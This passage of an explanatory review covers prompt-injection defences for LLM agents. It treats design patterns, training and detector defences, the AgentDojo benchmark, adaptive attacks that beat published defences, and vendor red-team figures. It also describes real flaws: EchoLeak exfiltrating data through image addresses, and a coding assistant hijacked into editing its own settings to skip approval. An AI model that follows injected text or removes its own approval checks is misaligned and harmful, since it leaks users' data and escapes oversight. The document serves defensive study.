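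The pattern works better for a short list of actions than for open-ended work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that handles requests such as finding all tax-related PDFs on a computer and moving them to one folder. Limiting the assistant to prepared commands would make it safe from anything written in the files, but most of the work would then be in writing those commands. The assistant would also largely lose the ability to search by meaning, which was the reason for using a language model.

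#### Plan-then-execute

Plan-then-execute lets a model use what the tools return, as long as the plan is complete before any untrusted text arrives. For the request to send today's schedule to John Doe, the planner reads the request and writes two calls:

```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The blank is the body of the email, which a model fills in after reading the calendar. Suppose the stranger again writes an entry telling the assistant to find the user's contracts and send them to an outside address. The model may comply and request a mailbox search, but the program rejects the request because the plan contains no such search. The model cannot change the recipient either, because the planner wrote the address before anything read the entry. The stranger can still alter the body of the email, as in the three-line workflow.

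The fixed recipient gives less protection when the user is replying to the attacker. In one of the catalogue's examples, the user asks the assistant to answer an email with the information its sender wants, using the user's recent emails. The plan must include searching the mailbox and writing to the sender, so an attacker who sent the email doesn't need to add a step. Hidden text in that email could make the assistant look for something more sensitive and encode it in the reply with non-printing characters, which the user might miss even when checking the draft.

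The guide *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends giving the executor, the part that carries out the plan, only the tools for its current step. If the plan is to calculate a total and then email it, the executor should not have access to the email tool during the calculation. This restriction matters because developers build executors in very different ways. An executor may be a simple loop in code, a small model that matches each step to a function, or a complete agent loop that works on one step at a time. If an agent loop has several tools, hostile text can influence which ones it uses within a step, even though the overall plan stays the same.

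Del Rosario and colleagues also expect the design to save money, because the large model runs once at the start and smaller models or plain code can do the rest. A person or a second model can check the whole plan before any step runs, which is impossible when an agent chooses each step as it goes.

The drawback of these designs is that the planner cannot learn from the results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a company assistant that answers questions from a database, such as which of two products has the better sales outlook. In the safer design, a model writes the query and the analysis code, and only the code processes the data. An injection stored in the database therefore never reaches a model, but no model can check the result to see whether the query answered the question.

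#### Map-reduce

In the map-reduce design, the program gives each document to a separate quarantined model (the map step) and then combines the answers (the reduce step). A hostile document can affect the answer about itself but not how a model reads any other document. In the catalogue's example, the invoice search, each model answers only yes or no.

An injection could still travel from a map answer into the reduce step. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues offer two ways to prevent this. The reduce step can be ordinary code, using a calculation that one false answer cannot distort much. It can also be a model with tools, as long as code first checks the form of every answer, such as whether it is a number.

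In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) tested a shopping agent in which a quarantined model read the customer reviews. For each review, it returned two whole numbers from 0 to 10, rating how strongly the review supported the product and how relevant it was. The program passed the medians and the number of reviews to the model that chose what to click. On 500 shopping requests with GPT-4o, the agent succeeded 22.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for a version that read the reviews directly. Injections in reviews turned the unprotected version away from the right product in 31.7% of the cases tested, but never worked on the protected one.

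The protection covers only the reviews, and a dishonest reviewer can still get a score of ten by submitting a glowing one. The model that clicked still read the rest of each product page, so the result depends on trusting whoever wrote that text. The test is also weak evidence of how much the pattern reduces task success in general, because both versions failed on nearly four in five requests.

#### The dual model and code-then-execute

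Beurer-Kellner and colleagues treat map-reduce as a special case of Willison's dual model, in which the planner can call a quarantined model whenever it needs one. Del Rosario and colleagues outline a looser version of the dual model. Their quarantined model may summarise a web page or extract information from it in a strict data format, and the planner then receives the result. An injection can pass through any free-text field in that format. Willison's design lets the planner read only answers that code can verify, and stores everything else in variables that the planner can refer to but not read.

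In the code-then-execute pattern, the planner writes a complete program that calls the tools and the quarantined models.

#### Context minimisation

Context minimisation deals with hostile text in the user's own message, while the other patterns mostly deal with hostile text in documents and tool results. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to offer a huge discount. A model first turns the message into a database query for current offers. The program then deletes the message from the context, so the discount instructions are gone when the model writes its answer from the query's results.

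Deleting a user's message helps only if its replacement cannot carry the same instruction. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, looks them up or asks a doctor, and explains the diagnosis. If the program deletes the patient's message but keeps the summary, the summary may still contain an injection. A doctor who sees the summary would probably notice a blatant injection, but not one written in invisible characters. The program could delete the summary too, but then the explanation could not respond to what the patient had said. Or it could force the summary into a form with no free text, which should work if a form can describe the symptoms. In all three versions, the patient can still distort the list of symptoms that the system looks up.

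| Pattern | What an injection can still do | Tasks the pattern rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Action selection | In the request, pick any prepared action and fill any gaps in it; in a tool result, nothing | Anything without a prepared action, or where a model has to use the result |
| Plan-then-execute | Change values inside planned steps, such as the body of an email | Tasks whose steps depend on what an earlier step finds |
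| Map-reduce | Produce a wrong answer about its own document | Tasks where a model must read several documents together |
| Dual model | Falsify whatever the quarantined model returns, including an address | Tasks where the planner must understand the text to choose a step |
| Code-then-execute | Change values that the program passes from one step to another | Tasks that nobody can program before reading the data |
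| Context minimisation | Distort the query or summary that replaces the message | Answers that depend on the user's full wording |

### Three applications

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications. They discuss how useful and secure each design would be, but do not build or measure the designs.

#### A customer-service chatbot

Their example is a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions about products and opening hours, and can file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. A badly built one might let a customer return somebody else's order. Ordinary access control prevents this by having the customer log in and giving the model no access to other customers' data. The remaining risks are that a customer gets the bot to say something embarrassing and publishes a screenshot, or that an attacker tricks a customer into pasting in a prompt that leaks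 the customer's own data.

The first design adds a classifier that blocks messages it classifies as unrelated to furniture. It would refuse few honest customers, but it makes one decision for the whole message, so it may let through an unrelated request if the customer also asks about a sofa.

A stricter design uses action selection. The developers list the requests that an honest customer might make, and the program compares each message with the list by meaning. If it finds a close enough match, it runs that request and returns the result. An attacker may be able to word a message to match the wrong entry, but every entry should be safe to run. The drawback is that the bot rejects reasonable requests that nobody foresaw.

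If the shop wants a model to summarise or format the result, the program can add context minimisation by removing the customer's message first. The model then receives no instructions from the message, such as one to put the customer's data into a link.

#### A tool for screening CVs

The simplest screening tool puts the employer's question, the job requirements and all the CVs into one prompt. A candidate can then hide an instruction in their CV, in tiny or white type, to rank them first. They can also tell the model to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company, which harms people whose own CVs contain nothing hostile.

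A safer tool uses a search engine to rank CVs by their similarity to the job requirements, without showing them to the model. A candidate can still write a CV to match the advertisement, but cannot use an instruction to lower a particular rival's ranking. The protection disappears if the employer also wants a written summary of the best candidates, because a model then has to read the top few CVs together. An attacker can get into that group by tailoring a CV to the public advertisement.

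Map-reduce allows more flexible rankings. A model turns the employer's question into criteria, and a separate quarantined model scores each CV or fills in fixed fields such as years of experience. The program then sorts the results. To add a summary, a planner that sees no CVs writes a template saying that candidate X is the best because they have Y more years of experience than the others, and code that calculates Y by subtracting one candidate's years from another's. Quarantined models extract each candidate's years of experience from that candidate's CV alone.

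Candidates can still lie about their experience, either openly in the CV or through an injection. For example, the CV that the employer reads might truthfully give three years, while hidden text makes the quarantined model report twenty. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest showing the employer which passage each answer came from, but they warn that such attributions are hard to make reliable and that people often ignore them.

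#### A software engineering agent

A coding agent reads documentation online, installs packages, writes code and publishes changes. Any page or package it reads could contain instructions to write insecure code, install something malicious or send out secrets.

In the first design, the developer must confirm sensitive actions. This removes much of the benefit of automation, and a hijacked agent can get around the confirmation step. For example, it can write code that requires a malicious package and wait for the developer to install the package when the program fails to compile. The second design lets the agent read only trusted documentation and code when it performs sensitive actions. This is safer if the developer has chosen the sources well, but it makes the agent much less useful.

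In the safest of their designs, a quarantined model reads the outside documentation and turns it into a bare description of the available functions, with method names of no more than 30 characters. The coding model sees only this description, without the explanations and examples that programmers rely on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an injection is unlikely to survive the conversion. Willison was less sure, because a 30-character method name can still read like an order to delete files. The limit makes an attack harder, but the attacker's words can still reach the coding model, which a yes-or-no answer would prevent.

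Jacob and colleagues later built a bug-fixing agent in which a quarantined model reads the bug report and passes on only numbers and choices from fixed lists, such as a file's position in a list, line numbers and the type of bug. With GPT-5.2, their injection succeeded against an ordinary agent 98.9% of the time and never against this one, but the share of bugs fixed fell from 68.3% to 45.0%. They had to design the lists by hand for this one task, and a deliberately misleading report could still send the agent to the wrong part of the code.

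### Whether the patterns could secure a general-purpose agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues believe that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" as long as both the agents and their defences rely on current kinds of language model. They recommend building agents for particular applications instead, and combining several patterns in each agent, because no single pattern is likely to cover every threat.

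They argue for this view but do not prove it. An agent that accepts any request will sometimes have to read outside text before it can choose its next step, and a fixed plan does not help in those cases. Stopping an attack then depends on the model resisting it or a filter catching it, and neither is guaranteed.

How much this claim rules out depends on what "general-purpose" means. Willison designed the dual model for a personal assistant that could take a wide range of requests. It can handle any request for which the planner can choose the steps without reading the untrusted text. Even a full agent loop can offer narrow guarantees if its tools are limited. The claim is most convincing for an agent with powerful tools and no limit on its tasks, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe current general-purpose designs in the same way.

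Dongol's proofs exclude agents whose model chooses every call, because without a plan he has no reference version to compare them with. This is a limit of his method and does not show that such agents must be insecure.

Experiments so far fit the claim. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) gave bug reports containing injections to a pair of agents, one that could read the report and one that could change the code. When the first agent could send nothing to the second, a stricter rule than Willison's, the pair fixed none of the bugs. When the first agent could send hints of up to 100 characters, which a detector screened for injections, the pair fixed 62.5% of the bugs, about as many as an unprotected agent, and blocked all the standard attacks. Attacks that the researchers adapted to the design still succeeded in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). None of those 11 succeeded again in five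 reruns each, so the failures seem to depend partly on chance. Hu and colleagues present the design as general-purpose and say that it has no formal guarantee.

Chrome has an agent that can act on almost any website, and its main planning model reads the pages it visits. Google calls that model "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection. Partly inspired by the dual model, the company added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which Google Cloud describes as isolated. The critic examines only the metadata of each proposed action and can veto any action that does not fit the user's goal. This reverses Willison's arrangement, because the model that reads untrusted text chooses the actions and the model kept apart from that text can only refuse them. The design keeps the agent flexible, but the veto depends on a model's judgement, which can be wrong.

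## 2024 to 2026: Training and filtering the model, in tests and in products

Most vendors have kept the agent loop and tried to make the model inside it harder to fool. They train the model to ignore instructions in data, mark the data so the model can tell it from instructions, or add a second model to detect attacks. The main model still chooses every step, so the agent can take on the same open-ended tasks. But the protection depends on how a model reacts to text its developers have never seen.

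### Training the model to ignore instructions in data

In April 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published *The Instruction Hierarchy*, which describes how to train a model to rank instructions by their source. Each training example puts an instruction in a lower-ranked message. If the instruction fits what the developer wants, such as a user's request for an answer in Spanish, the example shows the model following it. If it conflicts, the model refuses or answers as though the instruction were absent. Instructions in web pages and tool results always count as conflicts.

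StruQ, from the same year, changes both the program and the model. The program puts the instruction and the data in separate sections, divided by reserved marker tokens, and deletes any imitation of those markers from the data. An attacker therefore cannot fake the end of the data section the way Mastenbrook did with Goodside's quotation marks. StruQ also trains the model on prompts in this format, including some with an extra instruction in the data section that the target answer ignores.

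SecAlign also gives the model examples of the wrong answer. Each training prompt contains an injection and comes with two answers, one that follows the user's request and one that follows the injected instruction. Training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second. Meta SecAlign applied the method to larger models in 2025.

All three methods rely on the model generalising from its training examples to attacks it was not trained on. Pant and colleagues argue that finite training cannot guarantee this.

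### Marking the data and looking for attacks

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and alter what it reads. Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, marks untrusted text with special characters or encodes it, and tells the model not to follow instructions in that text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after each tool result, so that the model reads the user's instruction last.

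A detector is a separate model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It usually reads each tool result before the agent does, and the program stops if the detector finds an attack. A detector can also check each tool call before the program runs it, and *StepGuard* (2026) tests a guard model that does this.

Two other detectors check how the model behaves when it reads the suspect text. DataSentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the word, it has probably followed an instruction in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If both runs produce the same tool call, the call probably came from the tool results, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

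A detector can miss an attack, or it can raise a false alarm and stop a legitimate task. Making a detector stricter to catch more attacks usually causes more false alarms, so a useful test has to measure both kinds of error.

### AgentDojo

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built a test that does this. It simulates four workplaces, each with its own data and tools. A user task is an ordinary request, such as counting the appointments on a certain day and summarising them. An injection task is something an attacker wants, such as having the agent email a security code to an outside address. The simulation places the attacker's text where an outsider could really have written it, for example in an email or on a web page. Every user task in a workplace meets every injection task there, which gives 629 test cases:

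| Workplace | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages and web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Ordinary code scores the results. It compares the simulated mailbox, calendar or bank account before and after the run to check whether the agent did what the user asked and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Some earlier tests used a language model as the judge, but an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

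AgentDojo reports three numbers:

- Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent completes the user's task and causes none of the attacker's side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of the 629 cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The attack success rate means little without the other two measures, because an agent that refuses every request would have a rate of zero. A weak agent can also look safe because it can't complete the attacker's task. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo can check for this by giving the agent the attacker's goal as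 an ordinary user request to see whether it can carry it out at all.

The first results came from a generic attack that told the agent to do something else before the user's task. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, it succeeded in 47.7% of cases when it addressed the model and the user by their correct names. The rate fell to about 23% when either name was wrong. The attack worked in 92% of the Slack cases, where outsiders wrote much of what the agent read. It never worked for one travel task, which required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email out the user's personal data, though the agent often did one of the two.

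Debenedetti and colleagues then added defences to GPT-4o. A detector reduced the attack success rate to about 8%, but its false alarms stopped so many legitimate tasks that utility fell sharply. A tool filter reduced the rate to 7.5% without this loss. With the filter, the model chooses the tools it needs from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside text, and the program withholds the rest. An agent that has chosen only the tool for reading email cannot send email, even if a message it reads contains instructions to do so.

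The tool filter is closer to the planned designs than to training or detection. Like those designs, it cannot handle tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads. In 17% of the test cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attacker's task.

### Attackers who adjust to the defence

AgentDojo's first attacks were not adapted to the defence being tested. A real attacker can find out which defence a product uses, try an attack text, and change the text if it fails. Debenedetti and colleagues expected such adaptive attacks to do better, and designed AgentDojo so that others could add them.

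Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. The researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions. Most of their attacks used a program that proposed texts, measured how the defended system reacted, and built the next proposals on the ones that had come closest. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand. Most of the twelve defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Ten of them addressed prompt injection:

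| Defence | Type | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the data | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Detector with a secret word | Every case tested |
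| MELON | Detector with a second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The other two defences addressed jailbreaks, and adaptive attacks succeeded against both at least 96% of the time. On a shared subset of the tests, one of the automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively broke every case.

Meta SecAlign reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's standard attacks, but the adaptive attack raised it to 96% in the same setting. An attack success rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never prove a defence robust and can at best show that a determined attempt to break it failed.

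The researchers gave their attackers advantages that a stranger writing a calendar entry might lack. The automated attack on the detectors received each detector's confidence score after every attempt, and the researchers set no tight limit on computing. They tested whether each defence could be broken, and deliberately left aside how hard it was to break. A defence that forces an attacker to make thousands of attempts could still be useful in a product that blocks an account after ten. The rates in the table come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

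The attacks got past the main model and all the detectors combined. Many of the successful texts looked like routine office notes, and a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate email. Nasr and colleagues still call detectors a useful but limited part of a wider defence, since they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. All twelve defences in the study rely on a model's behaviour, so its results are not direct evidence about rules that code enforces. Other researchers have since tested attacks on such rules.

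### One attempt, ten and a hundred

Developers now publish some results for attackers who try repeatedly in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's safety tests. In November 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 included a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers and runs public contests for attackers. Gray Swan chose contest attacks that had worked on several models and measured how often at least one attack succeeded within one, ten and a hundred attempts.

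The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% as the number of attempts increases. Rival models had rates of up to 92%. These figures may come from the version of the benchmark that adds jailbreaks and direct attacks to the indirect ones, so they are more useful for showing how success grows with the number of attempts than for measuring indirect injection alone.

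Suppose that every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)^*k*,

which is 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The real figure is a little lower at ten and far lower at a hundred. The likely reason is that the targets differ. Some fall to many attacks, while others resist nearly all of them, and further attempts on a resistant target achieve little. A simple model with two kinds of target fits all three figures. In it, 63% of the targets fall with a chance of 7.5% per attempt, and the remaining 37% never fall:

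| Attempts | Reported | Every target equally weak | 63% of targets weak, 37% immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Other mixtures could give similar numbers, so the fit does not prove that the targets divide this neatly. But it does show why developers can learn little about their own product from an average or a simple extrapolation. A product that resembles the weak targets will almost certainly fail against a patient attacker, despite the low 4.7% figure, while one that resembles the others may resist for a long time. The "immune" targets are immune only to this collection of attacks, and Anthropic's card warns that determined attackers who work on a specific weakness will probably do better.

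For coding, Anthropic used a different test, in which Gray Swan's Shade tool adapts its attacks over 200 attempts. Opus 4.5 did much better than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released two months earlier:

| Model | Mode | 1 attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Extended thinking (reasons at length first) | 0.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Standard | 0.7% | 17.5% |
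| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Extended thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Standard | 29.9% | 87.5% |

These results are the best evidence in the card that developers can make a model much harder to hijack. They also show that the risk depends strongly on how many times an attacker tries, since the rate for Opus 4.5 with extended thinking rose more than thirtyfold between the first attempt and the 200th.

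### System cards and independent tests in 2026

In 2026, results improved on some tasks but not on others. According to VentureBeat, no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding test in February, even after 200 attempts. But when the model controlled a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

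Opus 4.6 did worse on screen control than Opus 4.5, which had scored a perfect 0% with extended thinking, but it may have faced a harder test, since Anthropic had said after the earlier result that it would develop stronger attacks. The test also seems small. Every 200-attempt figure for screen control in both cards is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests about 14 scenarios. Zero successful attacks in 14 scenarios would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 20%.

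In July, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reported a Gray Swan test of indirect injection. Schneier (2026) quotes the comparison with other models in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Attackers succeeded in 0.2% of single attempts against Opus 5, compared with 0.5% against Opus 4.8. In December, Gray Swan published its own results in a public tracker, which iAfrica describes in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds the figure for Moonshot's Kimi model.

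| Model | Published | Share compromised within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 5.5% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | July | 16.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 20.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | December | 2.3% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | December | 2.5% |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | December | 64.7% |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December | 94.3% |

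The two sets of figures may come from different versions of the test, so small differences between July and December mean little. In July, only Anthropic's models had rates below 16%, and by December Google's had reached a similar level. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally did worse than closed ones. A company that builds an agent on an open-weight model may therefore get very little protection from training, whereas the steps of a workflow stay fixed whichever model the company uses.

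Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself and keeps control of the findings. It also does private evaluations for AI developers, and it designed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose model came last in the published injection figures.

In OpenAI's tests, its models resisted direct attacks, which a user types, better than indirect attacks, which arrive in data. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones in OpenAI's October tests. It failed against about one in 10,000 direct attacks and one in 35 indirect attacks, and the indirect rate is the relevant one for an email assistant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for the previous generation.

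The most favourable result is for web browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent faces, a true attack success rate of up to about 2% could still produce no successes in the test. The scenarios also use only known techniques, and attackers will look for new ones.

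Tests like these go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models had already "saturated" the commonly used tests, scoring too well for the tests to show further progress. OpenAI therefore trained a model to attack its other models, and uses the successful attacks to improve them. VentureBeat compared what four developers had published by late May 2026 and found that they disclosed very different amounts. Anthropic gave results for four kinds of task, with repeated attempts for several of them. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind, and Google's documents for its Gemini 3 models contained no injection test.

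A low rate can still mean many victims. If a million agents read a hostile page and 0.2% follow its instructions, the attacker controls 2,000 agents, though the number for any particular page could be far higher or lower.

### What the model chose in three product flaws

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Security found it, and Microsoft announced a fix in June 2025. In the attack, an outsider sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asks Copilot a related question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. The model then puts confidential data in the address of an image, and the data leaks when the image loads automatically. As Cross notes, the victim does not have to click on anything. The email got past Microsoft's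 detector for injected instructions, but the company said it knew of no affected customers.

Copilot retrieved text, wrote an answer and displayed it, and the attack did not need to change the order of those steps. The model chose only the answer's contents, including the image's address. A workflow with the same three steps would also have leaked the data. Code could have stopped the leak by refusing to load images from answers, or by keeping strangers' emails out of any prompt that also contained confidential documents. Microsoft restricted outside links and images, but the researchers found gaps in the restrictions.

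The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that hostile text in a project could make GitHub's Copilot coding assistant change its own settings so that it no longer asked the programmer for approval. It could then run any command on the programmer's computer. Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2025-53773, in August 2025. The model chose both to edit the settings and to run the command. A fixed sequence of steps would have prevented this, but would not suit an assistant that has to decide which files to edit as it works. A narrower rule in code would also have prevented it, by stopping the assistant from changing its own permissions without the programmer's consent.

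The GitHub server that Willison used as an example of the lethal trifecta failed in a similar way. In May 2025, the security company Invariant Labs had an agent look through the problem reports on a user's public project. One report contained an injection, which led the agent to read the user's private projects and publish details from them. The model controlled both steps, and the user had requested neither. Code that limited each session to one project would have stopped the agent from reading the private projects without restricting its work on the public one.

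In both coding cases, the effective rule limits what the agent may do but doesn't set the order of its work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card*, from November 2025, lists two such limits for its coding model, along with training against prompt injection. The limits are a sandbox, which confines the agent to part of the computer, and a setting that controls its network access.

### Injections on the public web

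Researchers found these three flaws before any known attacker used them. In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint each reported on injections that other people had placed on real websites. Google had searched several versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. SecurityWeek reports that Google's researchers considered the attacks fairly unsophisticated. According to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, they expected the attacks to become more sophisticated because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers are using agents to automate their own work.

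Forcepoint identified ten injections on live sites. According to a summary by Particle News, these included attempts to delete files, send $5,000 through PayPal and obtain a secret key for a software service. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but some sites shared a template, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tools.

These scans show that people outside research laboratories are now attempting these attacks, but not whether any agent obeyed. A 32% rise is also a poor measure of the size of the threat without the starting number. And an archive of public pages leaves out private email, shared documents and calendar invitations, where an attacker can target a particular person.

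Each of the three attempts can succeed only if the program is able to take the action it calls for, so a workflow that only fetches a page and displays a summary could not send the $5,000. Forcepoint likewise says that the damage grows with the AI system's privileges.

### One layer among several

Vendors no longer promise to eliminate prompt injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved. Gavish writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that it "is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on". In its card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic likewise presents its results as progress and says that the problem remains.

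Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that developers should concentrate on safeguards in ordinary code that limit what the system can do, and should not rely on keeping hostile text away from the model. He suggests a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the developer would let the stranger do. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model.

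He still recommends marking data, because it makes attacks harder. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can keep rewording the text, and he warns buyers against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He also advises developers to record what the model does and look for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine their text over many attempts and the early failures may reveal them.

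Training and filters can still be useful even though adaptive attacks beat them, because an attacker who needs a hundred attempts leaves more evidence than one who succeeds on the first, and gives the developer time to respond. This helps only if the attempts reach a system the developer monitors. An attacker who can practise on a private copy of the same model may need only one attempt on the real target.

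Layering defenses also helps less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. A detector that misses 10% of attacks and a model that obeys 2% would together let through 0.2% if their failures were independent, but adaptive attackers look for texts that defeat both at once. In Anthropic's screen-control tests, safeguards lowered the attack success rate over 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 in standard mode from 28.6% to 14.3%. They made no improvement for Sonnet 4.5, whose rate was 85.7% without them and 92.9% with them, a difference of one scenario if the test had 14.

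These defences are still useful when fixed code controls the workflow. In the three-line calendar workflow, the stranger can still influence the wording of the email to John Doe, and no rule about steps or recipients will catch that. A model that has learned to ignore instructions in calendar entries may leave out the stranger's additions.

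## 2024 to 2026: Planners that write a program, and labels that follow the data

In Willison's dual-model design, hostile text can still change the values that the planned steps use, such as the address a document is sent to. Code can catch this only if it records where each value came from. Computer security researchers worked out rules for such records, called information-flow control, in the 1970s, and from 2024 on several groups applied them to agents.

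### Labels and how they combine

A label is a mark attached to a value that records where the value came from and who may see it. Dorothy Denning's 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* arranges labels in a lattice. Some labels in a lattice are above others, and any two labels *a* and *b* have a join, *a* ⊔ *b*, which is the lowest label at or above both. With ⊑ standing for "at or below", there are two rules:

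- Data may move from *x* to *y* only if label(*x*) ⊑ label(*y*).
- A value computed from *x* and *y* has the label label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*).

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, Microsoft, 2025) uses two kinds of label. An integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), with T below U. Untrusted data may not go where the program requires trusted data, and text made from both kinds is untrusted, because the join of the two labels, T ⊔ U, is U. A confidentiality label is the set of people who may read a value. A smaller set is a higher label, and the join of two sets keeps only the readers they share. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

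Kenneth Biba's integrity model, also from the 1970s, adds rules for whoever acts on the data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) applies its two rules to agents. A person or program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's trust level, and neither may write to anything above its own level. Biba's scale has trusted data at the top, the reverse of the lattice described earlier, but the effect is the same.

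Under these rules, a model that has read a stranger's calendar entry drops to the stranger's trust level and may no longer trigger a consequential action. In an agent loop, this would stop the search for the user's contracts as well as the email to the boss, because the same model has to request both.

### The calendar labels, worked out by hand

Suppose today's calendar has three entries. The user wrote two, a dentist's appointment at nine and a budget meeting at eleven with John Doe, the boss. The stranger sent the third, an invitation to a call at three. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a natural way to label such entries. An entry's readers are the user and the people invited, and its description is trusted if the user wrote it. The other labels follow from the join rule.

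| Value | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Dentist at nine | T | The user |
| Budget meeting at eleven | T | The user, the boss |
| Call at three, from the stranger | U | The user, the stranger |
| A schedule made from all three | T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U | The user |
| The boss's address, typed by the user | T | Anyone |
| An address that a model found in the entries | U | The user |

The schedule is untrusted because one of its three sources is. Only the user may read it, because it includes a dentist appointment to which the boss was not invited. If the program applied both labels strictly, it could not send the schedule to the boss, even though the user asked it to.

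A usable system therefore needs a policy, a rule for when the program may act despite a label. Costa and colleagues argue that a program can treat declassification, the release of data to people outside its set of readers, as intentional if only trusted information led to it. The stranger did not influence the decision to email the boss, so the program can assume that the user meant to share the dentist's appointment.

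### Showing the planner only trusted results

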